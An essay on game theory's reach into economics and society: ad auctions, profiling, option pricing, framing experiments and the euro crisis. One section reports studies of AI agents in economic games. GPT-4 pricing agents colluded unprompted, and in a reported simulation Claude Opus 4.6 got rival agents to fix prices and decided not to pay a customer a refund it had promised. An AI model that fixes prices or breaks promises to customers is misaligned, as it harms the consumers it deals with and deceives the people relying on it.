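Search advertising shows why a company would want such a rule. In the late 1990s the search company GoTo, later called Overture, sold places beside its results to the highest bidders, who paid what they bid. Advertisers used software to outbid one another by a cent at a time until one gave up and dropped to a low bid, and then the climb began again. These programs really were watching their rivals. In 2002 Google adopted a version of the second-price rule in which each advertiser pays just enough per click to keep his place above the next one. (From the start, Google's ranking also took into account how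 often people clicked on each ad.)

However, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz showed in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (2007) that honest bidding is not always best when several places are for sale. Suppose a click is worth €10 to Anna, €8 to Ben and €5 to Clara, and the top place brings 100 clicks and the second place 80. If all three bid honestly, Anna gets the top place at €8 a click and gains 100 × €2 = €200. If she bids €7 instead, she gets the second place at €5 a click and gains 80 × €5 = €400.

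Another rule gives advertisers a reason to bid honestly again by charging each of them what their presence costs the others. Without Anna, Ben would move up and get 20 more clicks, worth €160 to him, and Clara would get 80 clicks, worth €400 to her. Anna therefore pays €560 for clicks worth €1,000 to her and gains €440. If she bids €7 and takes second place, she displaces only Clara, pays €400 for clicks worth €800 and gains €400, so she does better by bidding honestly. Facebook adopted this rule for its advertising.

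Much of the industry has since moved away from second prices. In 2019 Google's exchange for display advertising switched to an auction in which winners pay their own bids, and advertisers now use software to estimate how low they can bid and still win. Honest bidding also requires trust in the auctioneer. If he can see Anna's €10 and slip in an invented bid of €9.90, her honesty costs her €1.90. In August 2024 the American federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had raised the prices of its search ads by adjusting its auctions. So game theory did get into the software, but whoever writes the auction's rules has the most power over it.

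### The digital double

Advertisers want to know who is clicking before they decide what to bid for a click. This is one reason companies compile the profiles that Schirrmacher calls the digital self. His example of the use of game theory in such profiling is Cataphora, a Californian firm that analysed employees' communications. In March 2013 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2013) printed a note signed "schi.", evidently by Schirrmacher, about an interview with Markus Morgenroth of Cataphora. According to the note, Morgenroth had said that the firm used game-theoretic models to uncover people's "true intentions" in their e-mails.

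An earlier article, MIT Technology Review's *Finding Office Buck-Passers, Heroes, and Shirkers* (2011), makes the software sound more modest. It tracked exclamation marks, capital letters, font colours and the ways people signed off. It also counted how often people ignored questions, and treated too many uses of "please" as a possible sign of powerlessness and frustration. Cataphora had developed these methods while searching company data for law firms. Morgenroth knew Cataphora from the inside, so he may have had other functions in mind, but those the article describes need only counting and comparison.

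Morgenroth himself warns in *Sie kennen dich! Sie haben dich! Sie steuern dich!* (2016) that algorithms create a "second self" and predict its future. He describes an applicant who loses a job because a background check lists him as asthmatic, when he had actually bought medicine for a neighbour using his own loyalty card. Morgenroth also retells the story of the American retailer Target, whose analysts noticed that pregnant women bought more unscented lotion and certain supplements.

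Such a prediction is calculated from proportions, without modelling an opponent or assuming that anyone is selfish. Suppose 200 of 10,000 customers are pregnant, and a shopping pattern fits 120 of them but also 294 of the others. Then only 120 of the 414 customers it picks out, or 29 per cent, are pregnant. That is excellent for sending coupons, since the rate among all customers is 2 per cent, but a similar error rate would be terrible for rejecting job applicants.

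People at Target added the strategy afterwards. They realized that customers would object to being watched, so they mixed the baby coupons with offers for things like wine glasses, much as Schirrmacher's trapper hides his trap under leaves.

Four months after *Ego* appeared, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' data from companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. In July DW told Schirrmacher that his book now looked like a realistic analysis rather than paranoia. Yogeshwar added that the surveillance went far beyond what the East German Stasi had known.

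PRISM confirmed that the state could draw on data that companies had collected for business. It was weaker evidence for another claim in the preface, that the new economy's predictions have the same structure as surveillance algorithms that recognize crimes before the perpetrators are aware of them. Under PRISM, the agency sent companies identifiers such as e-mail addresses and received the communications connected with them, which is a search that requires neither a theory of the suspect's mind nor game theory.

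### Rubinstein's fables

Schirrmacher's note accompanied an essay by Ariel Rubinstein, one of the best-known game theorists, and presented him as an ally against the use of such models. In the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Rubinstein called game theory a collection of fables and proverbs, which may change how we look at a situation but can't tell us what will happen. After almost forty years in the field, he was still looking for a single application in his daily life, and he wouldn't hire a game theorist as a strategic adviser. His objection is awkward for Schirrmacher, because if Rubinstein is right, hedge funds and governments can't be running the world with game theory.

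His example is a game of hide-and-seek. A ruler hides in one of four castles along a river, and an attacker can search only one. The second castle is gilded and the others are white. In theory, both players should choose each castle with a probability of one quarter, since any preference would help the opponent. The attacker would then find the ruler 25 per cent of the time. In experiments with students, 40 per cent of the players on each side chose the third castle, about 25 per cent chose the gilded one, and the rest chose one of the two end castles. The attackers succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Rubinstein adds that the numbers would change if readers learned of them, because people, unlike stones and butterflies, understand predictions about themselves.

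The theory failed as a forecast but does rather well as advice. An attacker who knows the students' habit can search the third castle every time and succeed 40 per cent of the time, whereas a ruler who draws lots to choose a castle can't be found more than 25 per cent of the time. Computers can follow such advice in much larger games. In 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University that calculates approximate equilibria, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands.

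The advertising auctions also count against Rubinstein, since companies have earned billions with rules that game theorists analysed and helped to improve. But in an auction or a card game, somebody has fixed the permitted moves and the payoffs in advance. Rubinstein's doubts concern nuclear deterrence and coalition governments, where nobody has done this, and his doubts about those cases remain convincing.

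### AI agents in economic games

Researchers can now investigate Schirrmacher's question directly in software by having AI agents play the games. These agents are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that presumably included plenty of game theory. They can make selfish choices without anyone having programmed them to be selfish.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Players that did well in one phase became more numerous in the next. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

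In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player facing someone who never forgives a betrayal should cooperate only if the chance of another round is at least one half. In one tournament where that chance was a quarter, Google's models cooperated in 2.2 per cent of their moves, much as homo oeconomicus would. OpenAI's models cooperated in 95.7 per cent and did badly as a result. Claude was the most forgiving after a betrayal. Since the same game produced both a ruthless player and a trusting one, it is hard to argue that every machine contains the same Number 2.

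The results in Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) fit Schirrmacher's fears better. In one of its games, each player has 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a common pool, which is doubled and shared equally. In a group of four, a player who contributes gets only 50 of his own points back, but if all contribute, each ends up with 200. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, contributed 20 per cent of the time. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step also made it less generous.

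More reasoning may have led the models to the textbook answer, since solving a game theory exercise means finding the individually best move. That would be a modern version of Schirrmacher's claim that strategists learned from computers to equate reason with self-interest. But playing for points with no other people involved encourages such an answer, and the result may not hold for tasks that affect someone's real interests.

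Sellers who cooperate on prices harm their customers, which reverses the moral of the prisoner's dilemma. In a 2024 experiment, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions changed the prices considerably.

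In February 2026 the company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had run a vending-machine business for a year in a simulation. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. Starting with $500, it finished with about $8,000 on average. In a version with competitors, it persuaded three rival agents to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. The model behaved very much like Number 2, but its instructions had given it Number 2's goal.

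## Does the model make people behave as it describes?

Schirrmacher's strongest claim in *Ego* is that models "create the reality they model", for which he cites the French sociologist Michel Callon. In 1998 Callon said that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He was applying an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who called an utterance performative if it brings something about instead of describing it, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married.

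Callon himself claims less. In a passage reproduced in Economic Sociology and Political Economy's *Economic Sociology, Homo Economicus, and Performativity of Economics* (2018), he writes that homo oeconomicus really exists, but only where someone has "formatted, framed and equipped" him with tools for calculating. One of his examples is a strawberry market in the Sologne, a region of central France. In the early 1980s an adviser trained in economics helped growers there set up an auction hall on textbook principles, and inside it growers and dealers traded much as they would in a textbook market. Callon doesn't suggest that they treated their families the same way. Schirrmacher goes further and writes that economists have changed the human soul more incisively than any psychology.

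A model can influence behaviour in at least three ways. People may learn it and start to think as it describes, or expect others to. Institutions may reward behaviour that fits it. Traders and machines may also act on its results, which doesn't require anyone to believe in it. Maki, in *Saving Austin From MacKenzie*, objects that the word "performativity" blurs the difference between making something so by definition, as a registrar's words make a marriage, and causing it. A theory can at most cause people to act differently, and whether it did so is a question of evidence.

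### Option prices in Chicago

The best-documented case concerns options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs €100 today and will be worth either €110 or €90 next month, and an option lets you buy it then for €100. The option will bring you either €10 or nothing. Suppose the seller of the option also buys half a share. If the price rises, his half will be worth €55 and he will owe you €10. If it falls, his half will be worth €45 and he will owe you nothing. He will have €45 in both cases, which is worth €45 now if we ignore interest. Half a share costs €50 today, so the option must be worth the €5 difference.

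If the option trades at €6, anyone can sell it, buy half a share and make €1 without risk. Such trades, known as arbitrage, push the price towards €5. Nobody needs to know how likely the share is to rise.

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for shares whose prices move continuously, and Robert Merton supplied a more rigorous derivation. It gives the price of an option to buy as

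*C* = *S* N(*d*₁) − *K* e^(−*rT*) N(*d*₂), where *d*₁ = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*.

*S* is the share price, *K* the fixed purchase price, *T* the time left in years and *r* the safe interest rate. N(*d*) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below *d*. A trader can look up everything except σ, the share's volatility, which measures how much its price fluctuates. But he can use the formula to calculate the volatility that an option's market price implies. If the model is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same day imply the same volatility.

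According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003), Black and Scholes found only an approximate fit between their model and prices in the small New York options market. An organized exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, and Scholes's student Dan Galai found that prices there initially fitted the model even worse. By the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies in Chicago had become too small to matter economically.

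One reason was that Black sold traders sheets of prices calculated from the model. Traders used them to find options that were expensive compared with others on the same share, then sold those and bought the cheaper ones, which brought prices closer to the formula. The model also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. It assumes that traders can borrow as much as they like, but American rules limited buying shares on credit. Regulators then exempted the exchange's dealers from those rules, as long as they held roughly the number of shares calculated from the model. A lawyer for the exchange recalled that, thanks to the model, he never again heard the word "gambling" in connection with options.

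Mixon (2009), however, concludes in *Option Markets Implied Volatility* that option traders were already pursuing similar methods of valuation and hedging, which the model refined, and that the opening of exchanges directly caused the boom. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) reviewed the research on Callon's thesis and found that it did not support the strong version, in which economists can make a theory true by construction. MacKenzie doesn't hold that version either. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, quotes him on the "crude claim" that any formula would do if people with enough authority proposed it. In the example above, if a formula priced the option at €8, anyone who ignored it could make €3 of free profit, so traders would soon stop using it.

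The good fit ended with the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 per cent in a day. At an annual volatility of 20 per cent, a typical daily move is about 1.3 per cent, so under the model such a fall is practically impossible. Option theory may have made the crash worse. Large investors had used it to design "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling share-index futures as prices fell, and many sold at once. Economists still dispute how much damage this did. MacKenzie calls such cases counterperformativity. He and Bamford define the term in *Counterperformativity* as the use of a model undermining the model's own postulates.

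In the almost four decades since the crash, protection against a large fall has cost more than the formula predicts. At a volatility of 20 per cent and with no interest, an option to sell a €100 share for €90 at the end of three months should cost 71 cents. If traders fear a crash and price this option as though volatility were 30 per cent, it costs €2.02, while options to sell at closer to today's share price may still be priced at 20 per cent.

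This weakens Schirrmacher's claim considerably, because an effect that lasts about ten years is not much like a law of nature. The formula fitted prices while traders used it and markets stayed fairly calm. After that, traders adjusted it to reflect their own fears by entering a different volatility for each option. Schirrmacher could fairly cite in his favour that they kept using a model they knew to be wrong, but they no longer relied on it to set their prices.

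Besides, the price sheets changed prices, not people's character. MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* describes how the Chicago Mercantile Exchange came close to not opening the morning after the crash, because its bank, Continental Illinois, was still owed $400 million. Leo Melamed, who had turned the exchange to financial futures, telephoned Wilma Smelcer, the executive responsible at the bank. Her chairman happened to walk in and told her to go ahead, with three minutes to spare. MacKenzie calls this a verbal agreement among three people who knew and trusted each other. But Melamed had also warned Smelcer that a refusal would cause the next depression, so a game theorist might describe the call as a well-aimed threat.

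### Labels, lessons and fines

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested how much a game's name affects the way people play it. A few dozen Stanford students played several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Their dormitory advisers had picked them as especially likely to cooperate or to betray. The experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" for half of the students and the "Community Game" for the other half. About one-third cooperated in the first version and about two-thirds in the second. The advisers' predictions did not help identify who would cooperate. The name also had a large effect in a second experiment, which used Israeli trainee pilots and Hebrew names.

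The name could have made the students greedier or made them expect greed from each other. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues separated these explanations in *Social Framing Effects* (2012). The usual effect appeared when two players chose at the same time, but disappeared when only one player had a choice or when one player moved after seeing what the other had done. If "Stock Market Game" made people more selfish, it should have done so in those versions too, so the name seems to affect what players expect of each other.

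Expectations alone can change the result. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, suppose that betraying a silent partner causes guilt worth 3, so that it yields 2 instead of 5. If a player thinks his partner will keep silent with probability *p*, silence is worth 3*p* and betrayal is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. He keeps silent if *p* is above one half. Two decent people who each put *p* at 0.6 will both keep silent. If a name lowers *p* to 0.4, the same two people will betray each other, and each will have been right about the other. This is the best support I know of for Schirrmacher's fear that a picture of people as egoists can be self-fulfilling. It also suggests an easier remedy than he had in mind, because the players' expectations have changed but their characters haven't.

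Economics students spend years studying the model, so they should show its effects if anyone does. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, reports an experiment at Cornell University in which students played a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Economics students betrayed their partners in about 60 per cent of their choices, compared with 39 per cent for other students. The gap almost vanished when players could promise each other to cooperate. Students of other subjects became more cooperative as they approached graduation, but economics students hardly did.

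The comparison leaves open whether economics makes people selfish or attracts people who already are. The three researchers therefore asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would, for instance, return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers shifted towards dishonesty most in a class taught by a specialist in game theory, less in one taught by an expert on economic development, and least in an astronomy class. But the questions were hypothetical, and when Anthony Yezer and colleagues left 64 real envelopes, each containing ten dollars, in classrooms in the 1990s, students returned 56 per cent of those left in economics classes and 31 per cent of those left in other classes.

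Later studies point more to who enrols than to what the courses teach. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) used records from the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to pay into two charitable funds. Business students gave less than others from their first semester, before they had heard a lecture, and the gap didn't grow as they studied. Daniele Girardi and colleagues used experimental games to measure students' generosity before and after four different microeconomics courses, and compared the changes with those of students who took none of them. In *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (2024), they report no discernible effect on students' selfishness or on students' beliefs about how selfish others were.

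A short lesson can have an effect, though. John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee (2018) randomly assigned people to brief lessons, some of which presented the assumptions of self-interest and strategic thinking. People taught these assumptions then played more selfishly in three of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The most likely way to reconcile this with the findings on courses is that a lesson just before a game works like a label, affecting what kind of situation players think they are in, and that this effect wears off by the end of term. Nobody has followed the participants long enough to be sure.

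Institutions may have a more lasting effect on behaviour. In his preface, Schirrmacher mentions fines for parents who collect their children late as an example of the stories in *Freakonomics*. This one comes from an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran in ten day-care centres in Haifa and published as *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. The fine failed as a deterrent, but it made parents more like homo oeconomicus, because they started to treat the teachers' overtime as something they could buy. Schirrmacher uses the story to mock economists, but it supports his thesis better than anything in the radar room.

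### Italy and the euro

Schirrmacher's own example is a report that the Bank of America strategists David Woo and Athanasios Vamvakidis published on 10 July 2012. They estimated what each euro country would gain or lose by leaving, based on its chances of an orderly exit, growth, borrowing costs and balance sheet. Italy and Ireland had the strongest incentive to leave and Germany the weakest. Nixon (2012) explains in *Italy and Germany's Endgame for the Euro* that Italy already had a budget surplus before interest payments and that its companies stood to gain most from a cheaper currency.

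The strategists then built a game with three moves, summarized in Hürriyet Daily News' *Ugly implications of a beautiful mind*. Italy first decides whether to leave. If it stays, Germany can pay it to remain, and Italy then decides again. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Italy gains 2 by leaving, Germany loses 4 if Italy leaves, and Germany can offer a payment of 3.

| | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|
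| **Germany pays, Italy stays** | 3 | −3 |
| **Germany pays, Italy leaves** | 5 | −7 |
| **Germany refuses, Italy stays** | 0 | 0 |
| **Germany refuses, Italy leaves** | 2 | −4 |

Once Italy has the money, it gets 5 by leaving and 3 by staying, so it leaves. Germany foresees this and refuses to pay. Italy foresees the refusal and has no reason to wait, so in equilibrium it leaves at the first move.

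Schirrmacher's summary, that the bank found a break-up acceptable, doesn't match press accounts of the report, in which Germany would lose heavily from a break-up but couldn't prevent one by paying. In his note in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, he also says the bankers saw the crisis as a zero-sum game. But Woo and Vamvakidis modelled the dispute between Germany and Greece as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would gain if Greece accepted austerity and Germany accepted jointly issued bonds.

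Schirrmacher's main fear was that Italy might become the emergency only because the model supplied the instructions and left out every non-economic option. This could plausibly happen through borrowing costs. According to Kennedy's *Italy Exits Before Greece in BofA Game Theory* (2012), the strategists wrote that investors "may be underpricing" an exit. If investors see a 10 per cent chance that Italy will leave within a year and repay them in a currency worth 30 per cent less, they will want about 3 percentage points more interest. On a debt of 120 per cent of annual output, that eventually costs Italy 3.6 per cent of its output every year, which makes leaving more tempting. LSE's *Italexit is not a solution for Italy's problems* (2017) warns of the same loop.

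The opposite happened. On 26 July 2012, sixteen days after the date of the report, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB offered to buy unlimited amounts of short-term bonds from countries that accepted a reform programme, and Chancellor Angela Merkel endorsed the decision. The ECB never had to buy any bonds under the scheme, and Italy's ten-year borrowing costs fell from more than 6 per cent in July to about 4.5 per cent by the end of the year. By then, according to the Financial Times' *How the euro was saved*, the threat to the currency's existence was effectively over.

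The game left out the ECB, which settled the standoff. It also assumed that Germany would pay without knowing whether Italy would stay. If Italy receives the 3 only as long as it stays, it gets 3 by staying and 2 by leaving, and Germany loses 3 instead of 4, so both prefer the deal. The ECB's offer was conditional in this way. Draghi's promise was also self-fulfilling, because investors who believed it stopped demanding the extra interest that had made an exit likely. The economist Paul De Grauwe had argued in 2011 that euro countries were vulnerable to self-fulfilling panics and needed a central bank willing to stop them. So the kind of economic theory Schirrmacher distrusted had also pointed to a solution.

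Fear of an Italian exit from the euro returned several times. Mediobanca (2017) estimated that investors put the chance of an exit within a year at 2.5 per cent on average from 2012 to mid-2016, and at 19 per cent in November 2016. In 2019 Italian politicians considered issuing a parallel currency, which Money and Banking's *Italeave* described as a step towards disaster. Italy still uses the euro, and the euro area has grown from 17 countries to 21.

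Schirrmacher was more accurate about the tone of European politics. In March 2013 he compared the Cyprus crisis to the game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other until one swerves. The ECB had threatened to cut off emergency funds to Cypriot banks, and Cyprus gave in. Greece did the same in July 2015. Its voters had rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, but with its banks shut and the German finance ministry proposing a temporary exit from the euro, the government accepted a new programme about a week later. As he had complained, threats enforced cooperation instead of politicians shaping it. However, governments threatened one another long before 1944, so these episodes don't prove that game theory taught them to.

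### Had economists already moved on?

Schlembach objects that Schirrmacher mentions research on bounded rationality only in passing. Herbert Simon used that term for how people with limited time and knowledge settle for a good enough option instead of the best one. Other economists studied fairness, often with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in Cologne in 1982. One player proposes how to split €10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A selfish second player would accept one cent. But most people offer €4 or €5, and many turn down offers below €2.

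In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on the same game in fifteen small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia. Groups that traded more in markets tended to offer more. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if contact with markets made people selfish.

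One of Schirrmacher's two replies is that behavioural economics, which studies how real people depart from the rational model, still accepts that model as its standard. He relies on Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer's *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010), which describes much of the field as neoclassical economics in disguise. A well-known model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt illustrates their point. In it, a person's utility is their payoff minus a number α times the amount by which someone else gets more. Someone offered €2 out of €10 would get a utility of 2 − 6α by accepting, and so refuses if α is above one third. Berg and Gigerenzer complain that people in such models still maximize, only with a more complicated formula, and that economists still treat departures from the old axioms as mistakes.

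They are right about many of these models, but this doesn't support the claim about selfishness. A person who gives up €2 to punish a mean offer may be maximizing something, but he is still not Number 2. The criticism is stronger against "nudges", such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they object, where a government decides which choices count as errors. In the interview with The Corner, Schirrmacher called it madness for politicians to think they could manage societies through behavioural economics.

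His other, better reply is that even a false model can govern people once it starts to "encode reality". The parents in Haifa faced a fine whether or not it rested on good psychology, and a lender's software can reject a loan application because of a crude score. But to support this reply, Schirrmacher needs to name the institution, the rule and the people whose behaviour changed, and in his opening chapters he usually names only the model.

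### "Do not play"

Schirrmacher's critics found no solution in the book, but he suggested one to The Corner: "do not play". For Europe, this meant that its citizens, not the stock exchange, should decide what a cooperative continent is worth to them and which sovereign rights they would give up for it. He also thought Germany's social market economy, which combines competition with a strong welfare state, would have been worth exporting.

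"Do not play" is weak advice for individuals. A job applicant who refuses to present herself online may lose to someone who does, much as a prisoner who keeps silent while the other betrays him gets 0. Changing the rules works better. If betrayal carries a penalty of more than 2, silence becomes each prisoner's best choice whatever the other does.

Schirrmacher's proposals to DW were of this more practical kind. He wanted people to have the right to learn once a year what others had gathered, stored and read about them, and he wanted democratic control of the secret services. He also called for publicly controlled, non-commercial European search engines and social networks, though he admitted they would be difficult to create. Yogeshwar added that if Google were based in Germany, he could ask a court to stop it from passing on his data.

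European law has since gone some way towards the first proposal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, anyone can ask an organization for a free copy of the data it holds on them, and it normally has a month to reply. In one case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The European Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. But people still have to know whom to ask, which would be unnecessary with an automatic yearly notice.

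The search engines have made less progress. A publicly funded European project opened a shared index of the web to researchers and companies in 2025, and the search companies Ecosia and Qwant have begun building another, but Google still handles about nine in ten European searches.
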